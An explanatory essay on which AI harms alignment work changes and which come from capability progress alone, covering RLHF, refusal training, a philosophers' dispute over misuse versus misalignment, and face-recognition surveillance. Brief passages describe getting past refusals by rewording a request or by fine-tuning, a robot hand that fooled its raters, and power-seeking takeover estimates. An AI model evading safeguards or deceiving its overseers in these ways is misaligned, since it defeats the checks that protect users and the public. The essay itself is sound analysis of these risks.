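# Which harms from AI are changed by alignment work and which come from capability progress alone

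## What alignment work is and what counts as capability progress

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems try to do what their designers or users want. Capability progress is growth in what systems can do, regardless of what anyone directs them to do. Examples include matching faces more accurately, writing better code, and keeping up a longer conversation. Some harms from AI come from capability progress alone. Better image recognition and language models would have caused them even if nobody had worked on alignment. Alignment work prevents or reduces other harms, makes some worse, and creates a few. The philosophers Inchul Yum and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2024 over which harms belong in which group, and the answer bears on whether alignment research benefits society on balance.

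People use the word "alignment" for several different kinds of engineering work, so sorting the harms takes some knowledge of how companies build a chatbot.

### From text predictor to chatbot

A chatbot starts as a base model, a neural network trained to predict what comes next in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) gives an example using Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush, moves on to the governor of Florida, and then produces scraps about executive orders, online gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3, a model that has had further training, responds to the same words with two sentences giving Bush's name and his dates in office.

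All this further training is called post-training. Lambert divides it into three methods. Instruction fine-tuning shows the model examples of requests with good answers. Preference fine-tuning, done mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), pushes the model towards answers that people like. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest method, rewards the model for solving problems whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics problems.

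The best-known RLHF recipe comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI made out of its GPT-3 model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for the model to imitate (the training set had about 13,000 prompts). The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, across about 33,000 prompts. From these rankings a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer a person would prefer. In the usual form it gives each answer a score $r$, and the gap between two scores sets the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

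$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are predicted to be equally likely to be preferred, while an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the rankings. In the last step, the language model answers about 31,000 further prompts and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty to keep the model from changing too much.

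Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time, even though the fine-tuning took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

But the model learns to produce what particular people approve of. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of their contractors and themselves, and the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. People can also approve of poor work. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people rated flat images of a simulated robotic hand's movements to train it to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the object instead of reaching for it, because the raters could not tell the difference.

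### Refusals and filters

InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when doing so could lead to harm, which Ouyang and colleagues thought was perhaps its greatest limitation. Developers have since added refusal training. In its simplest form, they mix harmful requests, each paired with a polite refusal, into the fine-tuning examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that making about 5% of the examples refusals is often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts.

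Disguised requests are harder for models to handle. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, two wordings of a question about igniting a firework compound from a distance. The model answered fully when the question was phrased like a technical exercise but refused when it was phrased as "tell me how to", although both asked for the same information. It had learned to react to the asker's apparent intent.

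OpenAI's replacement, which it used for GPT-5, scores the answer instead. The reward is $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, each between 0 and 1. With invented numbers, a detailed and dangerous answer might have $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0$, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal with $h = 0.2$ and $s = 1$ would get 0.2, and general safety advice that leaves out the dangerous details might get 0.6. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that were designed to differ only in this part of their training. The model with the new reward was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on openly malicious ones. OpenAI ran this test itself, on prompts from its own users, and a model did much of the grading. The result is therefore decent evidence about the method, but weaker evidence about how much harm it prevents.

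Filters work outside the model. A separate classifier estimates how likely a request or reply is to be harmful, and the provider blocks the exchange if the estimate is too high. Providers can also restrict risky functions to vetted customers, cap the number of requests, or close accounts. All of these measures depend on the provider running the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model (one with public parameters) can run it without the provider's filters. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a tiny amount of further fine-tuning can overwrite it.

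The stakes have risen as models have become more capable. By late 2026 developers are post-training models as agents, which Lambert describes as reasoning through a problem in long chains of steps and calling outside tools along the way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks under malicious use, along with the more familiar problems of manipulation and criminal use of generated content.

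### Narrow and broad alignment

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call a system aligned "in a narrow technical sense" if it tries to do what its designers or users want, a definition they trace in part to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A system aligned in this sense can still misunderstand an instruction or lack the skill to carry it out. The definition leaves open which goals people ought to give the system, which is an ethical question. In the broad sense, an aligned system is one whose behaviour is good for society, so alignment includes that ethical question too.

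Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a message that will trick pensioners into giving up their bank details, and the chatbot writes a good one. In the narrow sense of alignment, which means satisfying the user, the model is aligned, and alignment has helped the fraudster. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that making models better at following users' intentions "also makes them easier to misuse." In the broad sense, the same model is badly aligned, and the scam shows that there was too little alignment work. Two people can therefore agree on the facts while one blames the scam on alignment and the other blames it on a lack of alignment.

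The narrow sense has its own ambiguity, because "designers or users" can want different things. A model that refuses to write the scam does what its designer wants but not what its user wants. The common industry goal of a "helpful, honest and harmless" model has the same tension, since harmlessness means withholding some things that users want. The narrow sense is still better for tracing harms. Under the broad sense, alignment could hardly ever do harm, because anything harmful would not count as alignment. That definition would settle the comparison before anyone looked at a case.

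### Where the boundaries are hard

People usually call refusal training alignment but often don't use the term for output filters or account bans, though any of the three might stop the same scam. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, groups refusal training with monitoring and access restrictions as defences against misuse, and separates it from them only as a measure inside the model. A workable test is whether the work changes what the model tries to do. By that test, refusal training is alignment work and a filter is not, because a filter only blocks the model's output. The line is partly a convention, so anyone who credits alignment with reducing scams should say which measure stopped them.

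The boundary between alignment work and capability progress is even harder to draw, because post-training improves skill and conduct together, often in the same run. Lambert cites OLMoE Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 between two versions that differed almost entirely in post-training. One explanation is that the base model already had the ability and post-training drew it out. Lambert thinks this fits light post-training better than it fits the most heavily trained recent models, because developers now use much more computing for reinforcement learning.

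It is unclear whether drawing out a hidden ability counts as capability progress. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 could already answer questions about code, but only with careful prompting, whereas InstructGPT answered them on request. This was more convenient for experts and gave beginners something close to a new ability. Rewarding correct mathematics is capability work on any view, while teaching refusals shapes a model's conduct. RLHF does some of both, and whether it sped up AI as a whole is a separate dispute.

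Christiano made a different distinction, between alignment and what companies use it for. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications*, he worried that companies would use alignment to train extremely conservative and inoffensive systems, and that people annoyed by those systems would turn against alignment. In his view, alignment lets a developer control whether a chatbot writes sexual content or comments on politics, but the choice is the developer's, so people who dislike it should complain to the developer.

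This seems right about blame, but it does not determine how much harm occurs. A technique that makes a bad decision easy to carry out can lead to more bad decisions, whoever is at fault.

Stephen Casper, the first author of the survey of RLHF's problems, replied on the Effective Altruism Forum. He accepted the worry about backlash but disputed that work against catastrophic risk is separate from work on present systems. He argued that present harms matter in themselves and that solving them produces tools and laws people can reuse when the stakes are higher. Safe self-driving cars, for example, need ways to detect and handle unusual situations. He also thought the field was losing natural allies by dismissing people who work on present harms, and that this caused far more backlash than bland chatbots did. His evidence for the claim about backlash is mostly his own conversations, so that claim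 deserves less weight than the one about reusable tools. If he is right about the tools, some of the benefit of work on today's chatbots will appear only in later, more dangerous systems and can't be measured by counting today's harms.

### Four relations and three kinds of harm

The effect of a piece of alignment work on a harm is a difference between two expected amounts:

$$\Delta = E[\text{harm with the work}] - E[\text{harm at the baseline}]$$

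The baseline is the world without the alignment work. The choice of baseline is contentious, and it can change the sign of $\Delta$. Once the baseline is fixed, a harm can be related to the work in four ways.

- Prevented or reduced ($\Delta < 0$). Refusal training turns away a would-be poisoner who has nowhere better to ask. If a library would have served him as well, the reduction shrinks towards nothing.
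- Unchanged ($\Delta \approx 0$). The harm comes with the capability. A program that matches faces against a police database needs no training on human feedback.
- Enlarged ($\Delta > 0$, with some harm already at the baseline). When Ouyang and colleagues instructed InstructGPT to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.
- Created ($\Delta > 0$, with no such harm at the baseline). A nurse asks about dangerous doses of a drug and a model with refusal training turns her away. Without the refusal training nobody suffers that particular harm.

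It can be hard to tell whether alignment work created a harm or enlarged an existing one. Casper and colleagues report that flattery of the user's opinions appears in models before any RLHF, that RLHF can amplify it, and that it is unclear how much RLHF contributes.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make the most ambitious case that alignment work can increase some harms. Their argument concerns AGI, hypothetical AI that surpasses people at virtually every kind of intellectual work. To cause a catastrophe with such a system, a person must get it to pursue their plan reliably, which an unaligned system would not do. Alignment techniques make that control possible, and anyone with enough access can reapply them to give the system worse goals. They grant that this is only a tendency, since a system might have the goal of resisting misuse, and research on keeping behaviour stable under strange inputs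 may carry no such danger. The argument is strong for autonomous systems that nobody could otherwise steer, but weaker for chatbots, because clever prompting already steers a base model part of the way. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but this fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples.

Harms also differ in who or what causes them. In misuse, a person intends the harm and uses an AI system to cause it. Shah and colleagues count this as misuse only if it goes against the developer's intent, which would exclude a government that builds its own system for persecution. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung include designers among the possible misusers, which is more useful here. In misalignment, the system pursues something that its designers and users did not want.

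Structural harm results from many actors' choices, each of which may be reasonable on its own. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to sorting every risk into misuse or accident. Their summary at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, mentions the possibility that AI destabilises nuclear deterrence, which fits neither category. Shah and colleagues define structural risks as harms that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls. Alignment work can still affect the scale of these harms, because a firm will hand more work to a system that reliably follows instructions than to one that does not, and the effects add up when thousands of firms do so at once.

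## The dispute over language agents and the baseline for comparison

The 2024 exchange grew out of an earlier proposal for making AI agents easier to align. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argued for building agents whose goals, beliefs and plans are stored in files as ordinary sentences. In *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, Yum (2024) agreed that such agents would be easier to align but saw this as the problem with them, because whatever helps a careful developer direct an agent also helps a terrorist.

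### Agents that keep their plans in text

A language agent, in this sense, is a large language model plus a program and some text files. The files hold sentences that serve as the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The program has the model summarise what the agent observes, then adds the summary to the files. It then has the model write a plan that fits the beliefs and desires in the files, and the agent acts on the plan.

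The main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident started with a written backstory that included an occupation, relationships and goals. The program logged what each resident observed, and GPT-3.5 rated the memories for importance, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for the next day. One resident, Sam Moore, had the goal of running in a local election and spent a day canvassing, and by the end of that day everyone in town was talking about his chances.

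Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this design eases three known problems with alignment. One is misspecified reward. In reinforcement learning, a designer has to express the goal as a number to maximise, and an agent can maximise the number without achieving the goal. Popov and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red bricks over. A language agent would be told in English to put the red bricks on the blue ones, and its language model already has enough common sense to distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it.

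Goals can also generalise wrongly even when the reward is right, because a system may learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to open chests with keys in a setting with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to one with many keys and few chests, it kept hoarding keys. A language agent that has read that keys are for opening chests should pick up only as many as it needs.

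The remaining problem is uninterpretability, meaning that people can't tell from a neural network's parameters why it did something. With a language agent, an overseer can open the file and read the plan. A less capable AI system could also scan the files and flag any agent that was planning to seize power.

To show how much this might matter, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from Carlsmith's (2021) estimate of the chance that humans catastrophically lose control of AGI. Assuming AGI arrives, Carlsmith multiplied four probabilities: that safe systems are much harder to build than similarly capable unsafe ones (0.4), that some systems then encounter inputs that trigger power-seeking (0.65), that this power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity (0.4), and that the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (0.95).

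$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.10$$

They argue that language agents should lower the first three probabilities. Dividing the first and third by ten and halving the second reduces the risk from 10% to about 0.05%. Smaller cuts of 50%, 25% and 50% reduce it to 1.9%.

They offer these figures only as illustrations, and the lower one looks too low to be justified by the design alone. All three cuts assume that the sentences in the files steer the agent. Suppose there is a 20% chance (an invented figure) that they don't, and that the risk in that case returns to 10%. The overall risk is then about 2%, forty times the 0.05% figure.

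Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a version of this worry, in which the underlying language model develops goals of its own. They reply that nobody tells the model it is driving an agent, and that its parameters don't change while the agent runs. To carry out a long-term scheme, it would have to leave notes in the memory file, where people could read them. This reply is weaker now because developers post-train models specifically to act as agents, as Lambert describes, so part of what steers the agent is in the model's parameters again. A reader of the forum version also objected that people plan with beliefs and desires they have never written down, and that it is unclear how much of that text can capture.

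Goldstein has since raised doubts about alignment himself. He, Cappelen and Hawthorne defend several challenges to its viability in a reply to critics, including the challenge that AI systems will form goals that conflict with ours.

The 2023 proposal set aside catastrophes that people bring about on purpose, and Yum's paper is about those.

### Yum's argument from easy alignment

Yum sets out his argument as three premises:

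1. Language agents make it easier to align AI systems with human intentions.
2. If so, they also make it easier to align AI systems with intentions that are likely to lead to harm.
3. If so, they make harmful AI systems more likely, and the language agent strategy will probably do more harm than good.

He takes the first premise from the proposal itself, so its defenders can't easily reject it. The second follows because some of the goals people have are harmful. Besides malice, his wording, "likely to lead to harmful outcomes", covers teenagers making mischief, people who give reckless orders while drunk, and a well-meaning person who builds an AI system to support a political party without realising what its leaders are like.

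One of the two claims in the third premise, that harmful systems become more likely, rests on incentives. Armies want autonomous weapons, some governments want to control their populations, and criminals want money. Better-aligned systems are more useful in general, including for these purposes. Yum adds that the mere belief that alignment has become easy is enough to have this effect. A group that would never have tried to build a dangerous system might try if it thought the system would obey.

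The claim that harm will outweigh benefit doesn't follow from this, since a technology can help criminals and still do far more good than harm. Yum recognises that the claim needs separate support, and he describes the support he offers as speculative, closer to futurology than to philosophy. He starts from a table of seven good and seven bad possible outcomes of "powerfully aligned AI".

| Area | Good outcomes | Bad outcomes |
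|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Better cancer detection | Advanced bioweapons |
| Education | Teaching platforms for developing countries | Misinformation spread through deepfakes |
| Assistance | Navigation for people with visual impairments; personal assistants | Attacks that make AI systems malfunction |
| Social and emotional life | Companions for people with mental health problems | Surveillance that erodes privacy and civil liberties |
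| Policing and security | Predictive policing | Scams and cyberattacks |
| Economy | Automation that raises productivity and growth | Job losses and inequality; market manipulation |

Yum expects the bad outcomes to outweigh the good ones, partly because some of the bad ones are irreversible. A bioweapon could in principle end humanity in one event, while none of the good outcomes would secure its survival for ever. He also borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A ban would have been close to unenforceable, and civilisation might not have survived. Yum thinks language agents move AI some way towards that situation.

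He also argues that bad actors face fewer barriers. A cancer detector must pass testing and regulatory approval, but a scam needs no approval, so harmful uses can spread while beneficial ones are still waiting. He adds that harm is easier to cause than lasting benefit. Diagnostic systems need continual work as diseases change, whereas a bioweapon is very hard to get rid of once it exists.

His answers to objections vary in strength. He argues that developers could not reliably restrict language agents to responsible users, because algorithms leak through hackers and insiders, and screening fails when malicious people pretend to be responsible or honest people make mistakes. He answers the proposal to train systems to refuse with an example from a journalist. ChatGPT refused to write her a phishing email, but she then easily got it to write a convincing tech support note urging her editor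 to install a system update. This was one exchange in early 2023, so it shows little about today's safeguards. However, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judged in 2025 that no laboratory had managed to prevent misuse of its models.

Yum's best answer is to the objection that malicious experts can already direct AI well enough, so language agents would mostly help everyone else. He points out that many would-be wrongdoers can't program, and that these people gain most from an agent they can instruct in English. Even a powerful organisation could benefit. One that wanted a bioweapon might hold back for fear that its AI system would make an uncontrolled mistake, but go ahead if it could read the agent's plan first. Readable plans, which make the agent safe for a careful developer, would also make it attractive to an organisation like this.

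### What Kirk-Giannini's replies refute

In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini agrees that malicious use is a serious source of risk, that reducing the risk of misalignment may sometimes increase the risk of malicious use, and that easier development of bioweapons is a real concern for alignment research. But he disputes the claim that alignment is likely to make the world less safe overall.

His first reply is that most of the outcomes in the table would happen anyway. Surveillance, cancer detection and educational software depend on progress in computer vision and base language models, and that progress would continue whether or not anyone solved the alignment problem. A fair comparison would be based on how much alignment work changes the likelihood and value of each outcome relative to a baseline. Yum had noted that other technologies could also produce these outcomes, but he still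 weighed one whole column against the other.

This defeats the table as an argument for pessimism. It also removes most of the column of benefits, since alignment work is no more responsible for better cancer detection than for surveillance. But Kirk-Giannini doesn't go through the table entry by entry, and his point is much stronger for some entries than for others. Matching faces takes no skill at following instructions, but writing a thousand scam letters, each tailored to its victim, takes some, as does being a good personal assistant. It remains an open question how much alignment work changes the outcome for entries like the last two.

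Kirk-Giannini's second reply is that the table leaves out the misalignment catastrophe that alignment research aims to prevent. To show that alignment is harmful on balance, Yum would need to argue that it adds more expected harm from things like bioweapons than it removes from things like a rogue AI destroying humanity. The closest he comes is remarking that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, such as when a carol-writing program produces nonsense. Kirk-Giannini answers that the worry is about advanced agents that competently do something their designers never intended, not about failures like these.

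The omission also undermines Yum's point about irreversibility. He found no benefit to set against human extinction, but averting an AI catastrophe would be a benefit just as large. His other two reasons, that bad actors avoid regulators and that harm is easier than lasting benefit, are weaker because they hold with or without alignment work. They could affect how fast any additional harm arrives, but they don't make alignment the cause of harm that would have happened anyway.

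Neither reply weakens the first two premises, or the claim that easier alignment makes harmful systems more likely. A method for getting an AI system to pursue whatever goal someone gives it will also work for people with bad goals. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) had already named this the "bad principal problem", where the principal is the person whose goals the system serves. Ball and Hackemann support the same point in *Position* (2026), where they call alignment methods "purpose-agnostic" and warn that their own field is building tools for censors. Yum's practical lesson that people with bad aims and AI systems with bad aims require different defences also still holds. Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment for the same reason.

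Yum seems not to have published an answer to Kirk-Giannini. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who cite Yum, treat the tradeoff between misalignment and misuse as an empirical question about particular techniques, which is consistent with what remains of Yum's argument. Kirk-Giannini gave reasons to doubt that alignment work is bad on balance, but didn't try to prove that it is good. Neither he nor Yum estimated the differences that would settle the question.

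### Adding up the differences

Kirk-Giannini first describes the comparison in terms of probability: an alignment strategy is good for safety if it makes a safe outcome more likely than the baseline does. That treats a wave of scams and the end of humanity as equally unsafe. His later wording, which compares both the likelihood and the value of each outcome, is better. It can be written as a sum:

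$$\text{Effect} = \sum_i \left( p_i^{\,\text{with}} \, v_i^{\,\text{with}} - p_i^{\,\text{base}} \, v_i^{\,\text{base}} \right)$$

Here $i$ runs over all outcomes, good and bad. The probability of an outcome is $p$ and its value is $v$, which is negative for harms. The labels distinguish the world with the alignment work from the world at the baseline. A positive result means the work does good overall.

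Here is an example with invented numbers. Surveillance is certain to happen with or without alignment work, but alignment work raises the harm from surveillance from 100 units to 105 because officials find the software easier to use. A bioweapon attack would do 1,000 units of harm, and alignment work raises its probability from 1% to 1.4%, so the expected harm rises from 10 units to 14. A misalignment catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm, and alignment work lowers its probability from 2% to 1.2%, so the expected harm falls from 200 units to 120.

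Someone who lists the harms of aligned AI and counts them whole, leaving out misalignment, gets 105 + 14 = 119 units against alignment. Counting differences instead gives 9 more units of harm from misuse and 80 fewer from misalignment:

$$(-105 + 100) + (-14 + 10) + (-120 + 200) = +71$$

The invented numbers favour alignment, but other numbers could easily reverse the result. If the probability of a misalignment catastrophe at the baseline were 0.02% and alignment work cut it by the same proportion, the reduction would be 0.8 units, less than the 9 units of added misuse. Much of the disagreement between people who worry about misuse and people who worry about misalignment could come from different estimates of this probability, which nobody has a good way to measure.

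### Three possible baselines

The sum also depends on what the world would be like without the alignment work. For simplicity, Kirk-Giannini supposes that AI research would continue at its normal rate with no alignment strategy. This same-pace baseline clearly shows the effect of alignment at a given level of capability. But research would be unlikely to continue at that rate, because a company that did no post-training would have fewer customers and less money for the next model.

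A slower-progress baseline assumes that AI would be less useful without alignment work, so people would invest in it less and use it less. Both sides of the dispute give reasons to take this baseline seriously. Yum says better-aligned systems tend to be more useful, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect language agents to be more capable than their rivals and easier to use. How much progress would slow is unclear, because clever prompting of base models would have made up some of the loss.

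Another possible baseline is a world in which someone else does the same work later. Companies have commercial reasons to make systems that follow their customers' wishes, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note, so if one group of researchers had not done the work, another would probably have done it within a year or two. Compared with this baseline, the effect of the work is the difference made by having it sooner.

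In the table below, the invented figures for the world with alignment work stay the same and only the baseline changes. Each figure is the expected harm over ten years.

| | Surveillance | Bioweapons | Misalignment | Total | Effect of alignment work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With alignment work | 105 | 14 | 120 | 239 | |
| Same-pace baseline | 100 | 10 | 200 | 310 | 71 less harm |
| Slower-progress baseline | 80 | 5 | 90 | 175 | 64 more harm |
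| Someone-else baseline | 104 | 13 | 135 | 252 | 13 less harm |

The misalignment column is surprising because alignment work, compared with slower progress, adds 30 units of the harm it is meant to reduce. Each system is safer than it would have been without that work, but there are more systems, they are more powerful, and people trust them with more. These numbers are based on a large slowdown and leave out the benefits that slower progress would delay, such as better medicine. They also cover only ten years. If the same dangerous systems arrive in year twelve and nobody has worked on aligning them, slower progress will have postponed the harm and may have made it worse.

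The someone-else baseline changes how to read the 2023 estimates. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say their revised probabilities already allow for how widely language agents are likely to spread, and they expect this spread to happen mostly for ordinary reasons, such as ease of use and customers' preference for systems they can understand. If so, a good part of the fall from 10% to 1.9% would have happened without anyone choosing language agents for safety. The estimate is a forecast that the world is safer than Carlsmith thought. The safety gain from deliberately promoting language agents is a separate and smaller quantity, though Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do think promoting them would help.

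Under this baseline, researchers deserve little credit or blame for making models helpful, because customers pay for helpfulness and someone else would have supplied it. Work that no customer pays for is less likely to be done by someone else. A researcher who makes models harder to misuse in ways that customers never notice may therefore make a bigger difference than one who makes them more helpful, even if the second researcher's work reaches far more people.

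The same harm can fall into different categories depending on the baseline. Suppose a fraudster who writes poor English uses a chatbot trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, to write a thousand convincing letters to pensioners. Under the same-pace baseline, he would have had an equally capable base model and could have got letters from it by showing it examples, so alignment work enlarged the harm by saving him trouble and improving the letters. Under the slower-progress baseline, he would have had no good, cheap model and wouldn't have learned to write the letters himself, so alignment work created the harm. Under the someone-else baseline, a rival company would have released a similar chatbot six months later, so the only added harm is from the letters he sent in those six months.

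The right baseline depends on the decision. A researcher deciding whether to take an alignment job should ask what would happen if she turned it down, and often somebody else would take it. A government deciding whether to fund the whole field can't assume that an equal field would develop without the money, and it also has to consider the pace of progress. Comparing a group's work with what others would have done in its place is also known to fail when several groups would each have done the work if the others hadn't. The comparison then implies that none of them had any effect, so dividing the credit among them takes a different method.

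A comparison has to use the same baseline for every row of the table. A defender of alignment research might measure the averted catastrophes against a world with no alignment at all, but dismiss the scams because another company would have made them possible anyway. With the invented numbers, that gives 80 units of good and 2 of harm. A critic can make the opposite mistake by blaming alignment for all the harm that faster progress brings and crediting it only with arriving a little early, which gives 34 units of misuse against 15 of safety. Both results are wrong because they switch baselines between rows.

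## Face recognition and state surveillance

Yum's table lists surveillance as a harm, and Kirk-Giannini replied that better computer vision would bring it with or without alignment work. He is almost entirely right about face recognition. His reply is weaker for surveillance of what people write, because language models can read the text and their developers can train them to refuse.

### How face recognition works

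A face recognition system relies on a neural network that turns a photograph into a list of numbers, called a vector. Engineers train the network until two pictures of the same person give similar vectors and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. The police store a vector for every mugshot or passport photo in their database, known as the gallery. To identify a stranger, the software converts the new photograph and compares it with each stored vector. A common measure of similarity between vectors $a$ and $b$ is

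$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}$$

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the new photograph gives (0.6, 0.8), a stored face at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and one at (1, 0) scores 0.6. The operator chooses a threshold, say 0.9, and the software reports every stored face that scores above it.

The system can miss a person who is in the gallery or name the wrong person. The US standards agency NIST (2021) tests commercial systems and measures how often each error happens at a given threshold and gallery size. A higher threshold means fewer false matches but more misses. A larger gallery produces more false matches because each stored face is another chance for one. If the chance of a false match were one in ten million per comparison (an invented figure), a search of 12 million faces would produce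 1.2 false matches on average.

Alignment work can do very little to change the harms of face recognition. The software takes no instructions and has no information about why anyone is searching, so it processes a photograph of a protester the same way as a photograph of a kidnapped child. A legislature can require a warrant or ban the cameras, but those measures restrict the operator rather than change the software. Many of the software's mistakes come from blurred pictures or from too few training photographs of some groups of people, and fixing them is capability progress. A system that helps to persecute protesters is badly aligned in the broad sense of the term, but it is aligned in the narrow sense because it does what its operator wants.

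### From vision research to patents

*The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) tried to measure how much computer vision research feeds into surveillance. It linked more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020 to more than 23,000 patents that cited them. *Nature* published the study in 2025, and Nature Asia's summary (2025) gives the same main shares as the earlier version.

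A team of six read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents line by line, including the figures. They recorded the most personal kind of data extracted by the technology in each document. Half of the documents had more than one reader, and the readers settled differences by discussion.

| Most personal data extracted | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, most often faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
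| Spaces people use, such as homes and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces of people's lives | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

Together, the first four rows give the headline result that 90% of papers and 86% of patents extract data about people. The category is broad enough to include a program that picks out the objects in a photograph of an office. Without the row for spaces, the shares are still 72% and 70%.

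Kalluri and colleagues searched the whole collection by keyword and counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one word from their list. By this measure, the share of patented papers that fed into surveillance patents rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s, and the number of such papers rose more than fivefold.

These figures deserve much less weight than the close reading. The word list includes "surveillance" and "facial recognition", but also "hand", "office", "purchase" and "recommend", so a patent for controlling a video game with gestures would probably count. The team checked ten patents for each word and dropped misleading words. If patents also grew longer over the period, that alone would explain some of the rise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a narrower definition in its study of vision papers, limited to algorithms such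 as face recognition that someone could use to watch individuals or groups. It warned that only a small segment of vision research may bear on any one concern.

A patent also doesn't show that anyone built or used the invention. The study does show that vision research was contributing to surveillance technology long before OpenAI published InstructGPT in 2022, since every paper in the collection predates it.

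### Police purchases and protest in China

Evidence about actual use comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether local police buy face recognition in response to unrest, and whether it then reduces unrest. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats from a database of news reports covering 2014 to 2020. They also searched about three million government contracts and found 28,023 for purchases by public security bodies from face recognition firms.

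The study compared each prefecture (a unit of local government) with itself over time, allowing for nationwide changes from quarter to quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter, or roughly 0.7 of a contract against an average of 1.7 a quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

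The effect on later protest is harder to measure. Police buy more face recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could wrongly suggest that the software causes protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which the police can't control. Thunder or heavy rain changes the chance that people gather on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in China. They tested whether weather that favours protest leads to less protest in places where the police have already bought more face recognition.

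A stock of police AI one standard deviation larger cut the effect of such weather on protests by about a quarter, and a larger combined stock of AI and cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone had no such effect. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies outside the police had no such effect either, which counts against the explanation that better-run places buy more technology and have fewer protests.

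The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. It isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level in the simplest version of the analysis, but it is once population is taken into account. Although the weather is close to random, the police's purchases are not, so places that bought more could still differ in some way nobody measured. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI. Their study is still much better evidence of harm than a count of patents.

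Under the slower-progress baseline, alignment work speeds up AI by making it more useful, which attracts money. But the money for face recognition came from governments. In the two years after a firm won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, and many of them were for commercial customers. Face recognition would probably have been about as good in a world without helpful chatbots, so alignment work makes almost no difference here under any of the three baselines.

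### Wrongful arrests and effective tracking

More accurate face recognition makes the police less likely to arrest the wrong person, but it increases the harm from surveillance by making it easier for them to follow the person they are looking for.

Kalluri and colleagues cite reports of at least four wrongful arrests in the United States by 2023 that followed false matches. All four people arrested were Black men. The count is a minimum because it includes only cases that became public, and it is several years old.

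Meanwhile the software has become very accurate on good photographs. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for one of the best systems in NIST's tests, made by the Japanese company NEC. The French firm IDEMIA claims, in an announcement carried by the trade site asmag, that its 2026 entry made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry at identifying people in visa and border photographs. IDEMIA is describing its own results, though NIST ran the test. Stills from security cameras are often much worse than visa photographs, so these rates are a poor guide to accuracy in the searches most likely to end in a wrongful arrest.

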